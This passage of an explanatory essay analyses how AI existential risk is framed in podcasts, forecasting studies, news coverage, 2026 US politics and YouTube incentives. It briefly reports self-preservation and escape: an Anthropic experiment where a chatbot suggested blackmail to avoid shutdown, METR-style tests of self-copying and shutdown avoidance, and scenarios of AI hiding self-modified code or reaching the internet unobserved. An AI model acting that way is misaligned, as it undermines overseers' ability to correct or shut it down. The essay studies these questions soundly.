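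They summarise this by saying that opposing sides rarely divide over current facts, but "rarely" seems too strong when nearly a fifth of the roots are factual. The method also makes factual disagreement hard to find, because it counts a clash only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same thing. If one guest describes how jet engines became safer and another describes software that always had bugs, both may be right, and the models would record no factual dispute. But each guest has chosen the facts that suit his case, which is what Entman meant by framing. Guests may therefore give listeners very different facts even though they seldom contradict each other's.

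The debate about jobs depends more on forecasts. In 2019 the investor Kai-Fu Lee told Fridman that AI would displace few workers in the next five years and many more after that, while the economist Paul Krugman saw no sign of robots taking all our jobs. Employment figures can settle most of that disagreement over time. The disagreement between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio is harder to resolve. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread without government help and about what society owes people who lose out even if the average person gains.

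Values account for 29.6% of the roots of disagreement in the debate about relationships, against 11.1% in the debate about existential risk. But guests also bring up values more when they talk about relationships, and once Koçak and colleagues allow for that, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. AI companions are one example of a disagreement over values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better at once. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute any such measurement. He prefers real human contact, so a better measurement wouldn't change his mind.

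They also grouped the arguments on each side by causal story. The most common pessimistic story about existential risk, found in 14 arguments from 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals pushes humanity aside. Optimists' reasons are more varied. Ten see no credible path to superintelligence any time soon. Five say that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals and so has no motive to attack us. Others expect superintelligence to arrive and then ignore us or make everyone rich. Evidence of fast progress would weaken the first of these arguments but not the others, so an optimist who gives it up may move to one that other optimists already hold.

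### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy appeared separately on Fridman's podcast in 2024. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and that people can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

LeCun argues that people can control superintelligence, partly because he expects it to emerge gradually. Engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat, then add guardrails as they make them smarter. He also expects many groups to be building AI at the same time, so good systems can be used against rogue ones. In his view, the wish to dominate is a trait of social animals, and nobody has much reason to build it into a machine. He expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did, through decades of refinement and without a general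 theory of safety.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that AI systems will keep improving and will eventually modify themselves, while also dealing with malevolent people. To guarantee safety, engineers would have to write the most complex software ever made without any bugs and keep it that way for a century or more. Mathematical verification can come close to certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code where nobody is checking. He adds that there is no second chance with an existential risk. He did not say that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely; the models added that premise.

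According to Koçak and colleagues, both men consider extinction unacceptable and largely agree about the current state of the technology. The models identified seven conflicts between the two arguments and attributed them to three causes.

The first source of disagreement is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Researchers could check whether each dangerous ability appears in a weak form before a strong one, and whether developers fix the faults they find before releasing the next model. An ability that arrived at full strength without warning would be evidence against LeCun's view. Steady progress would support his view of the pace, but it wouldn't refute Yampolskiy, because a gradual path can still end in a system that rewrites itself. The two forecasts are therefore not entirely incompatible, although the models treated them as if they were.

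Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether good AI systems could contain a rogue one. Researchers could set attacking and defending agents against each other on a closed network and see how the result changes as the attacker becomes more capable than the defender. They could also measure how long the leading company stays ahead, which would test LeCun's expectation that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry. If the lead grew from months to years, the good systems he is counting on might be too weak to stop a rogue one.

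The third source of disagreement is history. LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy replies that this pattern covers only mistakes people could recover from. Historians can count how often defences arrived and how long they took, but they can't find a case in which humanity failed to recover, because no one would have survived to record it. Similarly, people recovered from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, as LeCun would expect, but that doesn't tell us whether they could recover from an attack by a far more capable system.

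In both the second and third root disagreements, Yampolskiy's premise is that there is no second chance, so the two may be one disagreement. According to the models' analysis, the remaining four clashes depend on the first root. Two of them are about guardrails. The analysis contrasts LeCun's step-by-step guardrails with Yampolskiy's demand for flawless software, and LeCun's built-in obedience with Yampolskiy's doubts about verification. The third is whether a better system is also more controllable, which researchers could study by measuring how often successive AI models disobey instructions when they have no sign of being tested. The last is whether AI is more like a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine. No observation can decide between the two analogies, but answers to the other disagreements would show which one is less misleading.

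LeCun says that engineers can build a rule such as "obey humans" into what he calls objective-driven AI, a design he recommends. He concedes that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are not controllable in this way, so his argument about obedience would not apply if companies reached superintelligence by extending language models, which he considers unlikely.

Koçak and colleagues say that the dispute is not a clash of values, but their extraction can't establish that, because neither man's chain contains a value premise. One person could accept both conclusions. Nobody can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail, but people still fly because airlines manage the risk well enough. LeCun and Yampolskiy contradict each other only if a risk of extinction must be ruled out, not just reduced, and that is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, purely for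 illustration, that the chance of an unrecoverable failure were 0.1% a year. Over a century, that would add up to almost 10%. Two people could agree on every fact, cause and forecast behind that number, and one might still accept the risk for the sake of curing diseases while the other refused.

### What the method can miss

Fridman chose the guests, so the count of 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones can't be treated as a survey of expert opinion. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, and later episodes were slightly more pessimistic. A host who invited more civil-rights lawyers would have recorded different arguments. Only 50 conclusions were about bias and discrimination, less than a quarter of the number about existential risk.

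The doctoral students checked the arguments extracted from the summaries, but they did not compare the summaries with the transcripts, or judge which conclusions contradict each other and which disagreements are roots. The percentages in the table therefore depend on judgments that only language models made for the full set. In the existential-risk debate, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict in about 74% of cases, and traced it to exactly the same premises in about 60%. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time. This agreement is high enough to trust the broad pattern, but not a difference as small as 40% versus 37%.

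The pairs also mix statements from different years. Dalio spoke to Fridman in 2019, and Altman spoke to him in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed what people thought AI could do. Some of the apparent disagreement between guests may be due to when they spoke.

Koçak and colleagues' method also handles awkwardly the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this "Distraction Argument" and two other sceptical arguments by hand. The argument is mainly about what deserves attention, so it can be sound even if the risk is real. The computer scientist Andrew Ng told Fridman that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job displacement. The models paired this with Krugman's view that automation is no worse a threat than in the past, labelled the two incompatible,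 and then found no premises that clashed. The method could easily miss a dispute between the loss-of-control frame and the present-harms frame in the same way.

Koçak and colleagues analyse what guests said in public and make no claim about why they said it. A chief executive may have private doubts, and a campaigner may leave out the part of his view that sounds strange. The interview format encourages this, because nobody from the other side is there to question the guest. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that warnings of extinction are speculation with no testable hypothesis, while Eliezer Yudkowsky described to Fridman how an AI might find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself unobserved. The root of that clash is closer to a dispute about what counts as evidence, although the models coded it partly as a dispute about facts. Koçak and colleagues admit that their five kinds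 of premise include no separate category for disputes about evidence.

### When the two sides did talk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and two were experts in the field. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

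The two groups hardly changed their estimates. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

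In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, these numbers cover only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control would not count by itself. This narrow definition may explain part of the gap between 0.12% and the much higher P(doom) figures that listeners hear on podcasts.

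The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would make the concerned group less worried. But for a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

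A worked example in the study helps explain why. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. Her estimate rises to 3.37% if the sign appears and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. The study rates a question like this as unusually informative for her, but either answer leaves her estimate far below that of someone who started at 25%.

Over a longer period, the groups were much closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halved population or widespread misery, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

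This fits Koçak and colleagues' finding about forecasts and causes, and they cite it as independent support for the claim that values are not the main problem. The support is weaker than they suggest, because none of the Forecasting Research Institute's four hypotheses was about moral values. The institute did find that the two groups reasoned differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

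One reader of the results suggested that the concerned group needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with the past, while a sceptic only has to point to the past. Pessimistic conclusions on Fridman's podcast did rest on slightly more premises, 5.85 on average against 5.47 for optimistic ones. If every step is necessary, a longer argument is more likely to fail. For example, six independent steps that are each 90% likely have only about a 53% chance of all being true. The sceptics thought catastrophe required a long run of unlikely events, but another reader pointed out that the concerned group thought the same of survival. The group began its summary of its own position with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out when they summarised the group's case.

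The two sides may have been closer on policy than in their estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues report that one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high.

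## How do news outlets and politicians frame superintelligence?

The best-known podcast interviews about AI risk are mostly about loss of control. News outlets covered it much less, at least until late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 7.2% of the articles that reported a harm or risk from AI mentioned an existential one. About half mentioned harms to society, such as lost jobs and fake election news.

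### What the news covered before 2025

Allaham and colleagues started with 1.2 million articles containing at least one of 41 AI-related terms. They kept those from national news sites with a known political leaning and retrieved the text of 42,853. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the others, so the sample leans towards free news. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then found 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact and sorted the impacts into categories. An article can count in several categories.

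| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, deception, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, fake nude images |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
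| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, carbon emissions |

The existential category comes to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles the researchers retrieved. Even that may overstate how often reporters used the loss-of-control frame, because a story about something else counted if it had one line about extinction. GPT-4o also put about 15% of impacts in a plainly wrong category when the researchers checked it against 1,060 that two of them had sorted by hand. Errors at that rate could change whether existential risk ranks above or below content safety, but they can't explain the gap between 7% and 51%.

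Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles versus 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risk most often, at 9.0%, and African outlets least often. Differences of two points may be due entirely to the model's errors.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined Swedish articles about AI from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and human coders found that most had no core argument about risk. Articles about short-term risks increased most after the launch, and articles about long-term risks increased only modestly. One of the long-term articles accused the leading companies of playing Russian roulette. An article coded as "no risk" argued that Sweden must invest in the data-driven economy or fall behind other countries, which is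 a mild, economic version of the race frame that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

The tone of coverage darkened after ChatGPT. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although their abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

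They used frame semantics, a method from linguistics in which a "frame" is the small scene that a word brings to mind, a narrower meaning than Entman's. The verb "warn", for instance, implies someone who warns and something they warn about. Software labelled these scenes in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers compared how often the scenes appeared before and after the launch. Scenes of warning became three times as common. The share of articles with at least one scene of danger, deception, crime or the like rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

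Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to specific abuses such as AI-assisted fraud. But sentences about broad or unexplained threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. When a reporter mentions "the risks of AI" without naming any, one reader can take it to mean job losses and another the machine takeover in *The Terminator*.

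The last articles in that sample date from 31 May 2023, one day after the Statement on AI Risk. The statement therefore can't have caused the change, though the pause letter of March 2023 falls within the period. ChatGPT may have caused much of it, but the researchers didn't test for causes.

Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues also found many negative stories. According to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary by one co-author's university, news articles about AI surged in 2023, and 46% of those about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) were negative. Gilardi and colleagues proposed their four narratives to explain what was competing for attention in this coverage. They suspect that commercial and political interests are behind some of the narratives, and they called for independent research into who promotes them. A story about a pupil who cheats with a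 chatbot is also negative, so the 46% figure doesn't show how much of the coverage was about human extinction.

Anthis and colleagues studied which ideas people combine when they talk about AI, using 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Their model clustered words that writers used in similar contexts, and the researchers named the clusters. On Twitter, the "existential risk" cluster included "take over", "destroy", "wipe out", "singularity" and "utopia", so people apparently express hopes and fears about superintelligence in similar contexts. The most similar cluster in the newspapers grouped "doomsday" with "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", which suggests that journalists often came to the subject through campaigns.

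Anthis and colleagues added detail to these clusters by interviewing people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times. Besides the debate about whether AI is a tool or a kind of mind, they found a debate about method and one about morality. The debate about method is over whether engineers should build knowledge into a system or let abilities emerge from more data and computing power. People who trust emergence can easily imagine a sudden jump in ability, which may delight or frighten them. Their critics describe language models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns without understanding them. The moral debate is over whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and most people who engaged with it stressed either the benefits or the risks.

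These interviewees are not journalists, and the researchers found them through LinkedIn, so their views can't be taken as the public's. The newest articles in any of these large collections date from October 2024, so they predate *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the call for a ban and the break-in at Hugging Face. The 7.2% is best treated as a baseline, since coverage may have changed a lot by 2026.

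### How reporters come to tell it this way

Reporters on deadline need authoritative sources who are available, and in AI many of those people work for the companies. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brennen and colleagues of the experts who appeared in American and British news over 30 years. Reporters favoured people from industry over academics, the ten most-cited scholars took up 70% of the space, and women made up 6% of the experts. The writers are a small group too. In another study that Ryazanov and colleagues cite, one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles from four outlets.

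After ChatGPT, quotations and references to leaders both became more common in sentences about AI. This gives companies an early say in defining the problem. When something goes wrong in a company's own test, its staff hold the logs, so on the first day reporters may have little except its account. Company documents also need careful reading when used as evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions that Anthropic included "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and treats this as a sign of how serious recent incidents have been. But lawyers put almost any conceivable risk in a prospectus, because investors can sue over one the company left out. The entry shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk worth naming, but not how likely they thought it was.

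Reporters also need a reason to write a story now, which editors call a peg. An open letter is an excellent peg because it has a date, famous names and a sentence to quote. A resignation is even better because the story can focus on one person. The slow debate over whether safety methods are keeping up has no date, so reporters tend not to cover it until someone signs a letter or quits.

The event that prompts a story also determines how much of the argument readers get. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk did not explain how AI might cause extinction or what governments should do, so reporters had to find both elsewhere or leave them out. A resignation shows that one person is worried enough to give up a job, but it is weak evidence about the technology unless that person also reveals something new. Coverage of resignations is also a one-sided sample, because reporters don't write stories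 about researchers who looked at the same work, felt reassured and stayed.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that shortening a warning can backfire. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" easily becomes "Superintelligence is coming", which investors and entrepreneurs may take as an invitation. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing advocates of slowing down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and the researchers say they did not measure how frames affect AI development.

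A reporter who wants balance and has room for two voices often picks the two furthest apart, because the contrast is clear and neither side can complain of being ignored. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) disputes this two-sided picture in its title, and its references include an article headed "Two warring visions of AI". Somebody who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth spending money to prevent fits badly into such a story, as does somebody who worries about both biased software and loss of control, which is Gilardi and colleagues' "balanced risks" narrative. A reporter who quoted the most extreme sceptic and the most extreme concerned expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's project would have missed that the two groups agreed on a good deal.

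In September 2026 reporters found an even better pair, two political opposites who seemed to agree.

### Sanders, Bannon and the Speaker

On 15 September, seven weeks before the midterm elections, the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* and Curi's (2026) *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* both put the pairing in their headlines. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* went further, saying the two had "joined forces".

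WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, opens by noting little sign that the two agree on regulation, although they shared a stage and both want curbs on AI.

Sanders's version of the loss-of-control frame was unusually complete by Entman's test. He defined the problem as AI that might surpass human intelligence and escape human control. He blamed profit-seeking technology leaders and a Congress that had been "asleep at the wheel". He judged the situation undemocratic because the public had had almost no say. As a remedy, he planned to introduce a bill with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to permanently ban the development of "superintelligent" AI.

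The permanent ban is also stricter than what the assembly's organisers had proposed a year earlier, when their October 2025 superintelligence statement set conditions for lifting a ban. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill's penalty would match the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes the danger vivid, but it fits the technology imperfectly. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, whereas a company that trains a large model may not know what it can do until training is over. A law against superintelligence would therefore have to restrict something measurable beforehand, such as the amount of computing power.

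Bannon blamed the same people as Sanders. In a statement quoted by The Daily Beast, he accused "oligarchs" of lying about the dangers and putting "the nation and mankind in jeopardy". On stage, though, he said, "We're not doomers," and most of his remedies concerned China. He wanted to restrict any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China and to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. He drew on the loss-of-control frame to describe the problem but on the race frame to propose remedies.

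The two could probably both vote for a law that held companies responsible for the harm they cause. But Sanders also hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met the following week. Such a pause works only if each country can check on the other, which would be hard if they ended all exchange of knowledge. Curi wrote that AI was scrambling traditional political alliances. This evidence suggests that AI has weakened those alliances but has not yet produced a new one that could agree on a bill.

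US House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, framed AI development as a race with China. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN. He supports guardrails but thinks companies, not Congress, should police safety.

Johnson is right that a ban binding only Americans would not stop a Chinese laboratory. Sanders's answer is the treaty. They disagree partly about whether China would sign one and whether anyone could detect cheating, and evidence could help answer both questions. But Johnson's argument also assumes that it is better to build superintelligence first than to have a rival build it. People who fear loss of control reject that assumption because they think it hardly matters which country builds a system that nobody can control.

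Sanders and Johnson also differ widely on how much freedom there is to act. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk constrain what governments do, and it compares those narratives partly by how much human agency they allow. Sanders described a "runaway path" but insisted that people could still get off it. In Johnson's account, Congress has very little choice because the pace depends on China.

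Meanwhile the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to protect Americans from higher energy costs when companies build data centres. Energy use belonged to the rarest category of harm in Allaham and colleagues' sample, but two years later it was the AI issue closest to a vote. Politicians and voters can both see energy costs in electricity bills. WKAR described the vote as a nod to voters' anxiety about AI.

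### "Super intelligence" at the White House

In the days before the assembly, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, President Trump dismissed their warnings as a "SICK conspiracy" and blamed traitors and leakers, The Daily Beast reported. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

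Trump's attack on people who warn about AI fits the race frame, with Americans he considers disloyal as a second opponent beside China. In early October, Mediafax's *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report, cited his earlier claim that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, and that America was ahead. Like critics of hype, he says the people giving warnings are acting in bad faith. But those critics think AI is weaker than its makers claim, while he thinks it is enormously powerful and sees the warnings as the problem.

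A week after the assembly, Trump moved to rename AI. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported on 22 September that he wanted official documents to use the new term, and on 29 September he signed an executive order to that effect. The White House published the order on the government's website as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), with a *Fact Sheet* (2026) that describes it as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence".

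Donald Trump's order, whose wording Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies must not acknowledge the old terms "in any applicable setting". They need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts, and the order doesn't apply to statutes, so American law still refers to artificial intelligence. The order's purpose section says the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It mentions science, medicine and "limitless opportunities", but no danger. This framing is closest to the accelerationist narrative, one of Gilardi and colleagues' four.

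Agencies had to start using the term before it had a legal definition. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until the end of November, to draft one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* adds that the definition has to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier". Such a definition would cover the best system of the day whatever it could do, whereas researchers use the word to mean a threshold that a given system may or may not have crossed.

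Trump explained the new name to reporters by saying, "We're using the word super because the other word is a fake word." "Superintelligence", which people had used mainly for a future danger, is now the official name for existing products. Tom's Hardware objected that this would cause confusion, since the systems of 2026 fall far short of what researchers mean by the term. It also credited Trump with coining the term, though the word was on the cover of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Sanders wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, but the executive branch now uses the name even for a program that sorts mail. Senators who support the bill will have to keep explaining that it would not ban such programs, and opponents have every reason to let voters think it would.

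Hindustan Times described the aim of renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence" as improving public perceptions of AI, after a backlash over electricity prices and jobs. A new name doesn't address those concerns, and "super intelligence" may sound worse than "artificial intelligence" to people who know the term from warnings about human extinction.

On the day of the order, leading technology companies also signed a separate document that the administration called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding",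 NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Auditors and board committees are remedies of the normal-technology frame, like those used for banks and chemical plants, which also have a regulator. These remedies fit poorly with a name that announces something unprecedented, and with Trump's posts two weeks earlier, since a danger that only conspirators believe in would not need an auditor. The Accord can be read as a tacit admission that there is something to control, or as Johnson's position in writing, with the companies policing themselves so that Congress doesn't have to. Both readings may be true, and what the companies do with their auditors will be better evidence than the text.

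The administration's website for the policy, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, said that the United States is in a "race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence" and that whoever has the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards. The site, at AI.gov, still listed "AI Education" and a "Presidential AI Challenge" among its initiatives.

In early October Trump announced a government group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States in the lead on the technology and manage the administration's dealings with the public about it. Gizmodo gave the group's name as the "Super Intelligence Force". Mediafax translated "Intelligence" with the Romanian word for the intelligence that spies gather. Mediafax also quotes Trump's latest post on the subject, in which he says the White House considers anyone who says "artificial intelligence"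 instead of the new term an "enemy".

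## Do platforms reward alarm about AI?

The evidence only partly supports the common explanation that titles about AI are urgent because fear gets clicks. In large experiments on news headlines, negative words raised clicks slightly, but words that express fear lowered them. Twitter's ranking system, which was built around engagement (measured audience behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares), favoured angry posts. There is very little evidence on videos about AI.

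### How a video or podcast earns money

YouTube generally counts an impression when it shows someone a video's thumbnail. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click, and watch time is the total time people spend watching the video. Advertisers pay to appear before or during the video, and YouTube gives part of the money to the channel.

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk on the YouTube channel Species, estimates that advertising on longer YouTube videos brings in roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views (*All of Drew Spartz's Comments + Replies*, Effective Altruism Forum). His shortest video, at 10 minutes, made about $4 per thousand views and his longest, at 40 minutes, about $7, because YouTube shows more adverts in longer videos. At those two rates, 10 million views would bring in $40,000 to $70,000. This figure illustrates the money at stake rather than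 Spartz's income from any particular video, and rates vary a lot between audiences.

Companies pay hosts to recommend their products during the show, and Spartz estimates that this sponsorship pays 5 to 10 times as much per view as YouTube's own adverts. He thinks podcasters can charge sponsors more per view than makers of long YouTube videos, who can charge far more than makers of short clips. These are one video maker's estimates, but they suggest that a clip seen by millions may earn less than a long interview with a much smaller audience.

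A free subscription brings in no money directly, but it gives a show a better chance of reaching the same person again. Some shows also sell paid memberships.

Advertising income rises with every view, so one hit can pay for several failures. Sponsors have more reason to care whether listeners trust the host and keep coming back, because a recommendation from someone the audience considers a scaremonger isn't worth much. A show that depends on sponsors can still use a frightening title to attract new listeners, but it has more to lose if they feel misled.

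### How ranking and testing affect the next video

The goals of YouTube's recommendation system are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise viewers' long-term satisfaction. YouTube tells video makers that the algorithm follows the audience. YouTube's Todd Beaupré said similarly in an interview covered by Search Engine Journal that the system mainly pulls in videos that suit each viewer, rather than pushing a video out to people.

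Clicks alone are a poor guide to what people want, because a misleading title can attract many. YouTube says on its blog that views immediately fell by 20% when it first included watch time in its recommendations. It later began asking viewers to rate videos in surveys, to estimate "valued watchtime", the time they consider well spent. In its *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, YouTube warns that people tend to leave clickbait videos early, which makes its system less likely to recommend them.

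Video makers can also test different titles and thumbnails for the same video. According to PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails*, YouTube shows the versions equally for up to two weeks, then applies the one with the most watch time per impression. Watch time per impression is the click-through rate multiplied by the average time people watch after clicking.

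Such a test can keep a frightening title from winning if it misleads viewers, but not if the video is just as frightening and people keep watching. In an invented example, a video about an AI experiment has a calm title that gets 40 clicks per 1,000 impressions, and viewers stay for six minutes on average, for a total watch time of 240 minutes. A second title promises a killer robot that never appears. It gets 80 clicks, but viewers leave after two minutes, so it loses with 160 minutes. If the video were as frightening as the second title and those 80 viewers stayed for six minutes, that title would win with 480 minutes.

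The test therefore penalises a frightening title only if it disappoints viewers. It also doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so a title with a false deadline for superintelligence may do very well if the guest spends two hours defending that deadline.

The choice of title often makes no measurable difference. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* lists very similar versions and too few impressions among the reasons a test may not produce a clear result. YouTube advises creators to test ideas that really differ, and to treat thumbnails as equally good when the tool doesn't declare a winner.

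When a title wins, its creator has a reason to write the next one in the same style, and later to choose subjects that suit it. Creators' beliefs about the algorithm can also shape what they make, even if those beliefs are wrong. In interviews for *The Pin of Shame* (2025), creators often said that negative comments lead platforms to show a post more widely. Some pinned hostile comments to the top of their own posts for this reason, even though reading them was upsetting. If creators of AI videos believe that alarm brings views, they will probably produce more of it.

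### From "blackmail" to "murder"

The best-known story about alarm and AI videos comes from Spartz, who told it on a panel in Berkeley at the end of a fellowship that trains online video makers to cover AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported it. Spartz had made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

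Spartz's channel has a little over 300,000 subscribers, so most of those views probably came from non-subscribers. The new title plausibly helped by getting more people to click. If they kept watching, YouTube had reason to show the video to similar viewers. A small early improvement can lead to many more views this way.

But Spartz's retitling was not a controlled test, because the two titles ran at different times. Other changes, such as news coverage of the experiment or a shift in whom YouTube showed the video to, could also have raised views. A fair comparison would have required showing each title to a randomly chosen group of viewers over the same period.

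People also remember the story because the change worked. A video maker who retitles ten failing videos and revives one can describe that success on a panel without being asked about the other nine.

The story is also weaker evidence that alarm works than it first appears, because the first version flopped even though its title already included the alarming word "blackmail". At most, Spartz's experience suggests that a more extreme threat can do better than a milder one. He later moved from AI industry news to stories about how superhuman AI might take over the world, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

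### What experiments on headlines found

The news site Upworthy ran thousands of fairer comparisons between 2013 and 2015. It wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. For *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues obtained 22,743 of these trials and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines. Those trials included 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks.

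The study used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by about 1%. The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word raised clicks from about 139 to 142 per 10,000 impressions.

If one word had the same effect on a video with 10 million views, it would add about 230,000 views, worth roughly $900 to $1,600 at the advertising rates Spartz reported. That increase is far too small to make an unpopular video popular. The effect could be larger on YouTube if early clicks led to more recommendations, which Upworthy's trials could not measure.

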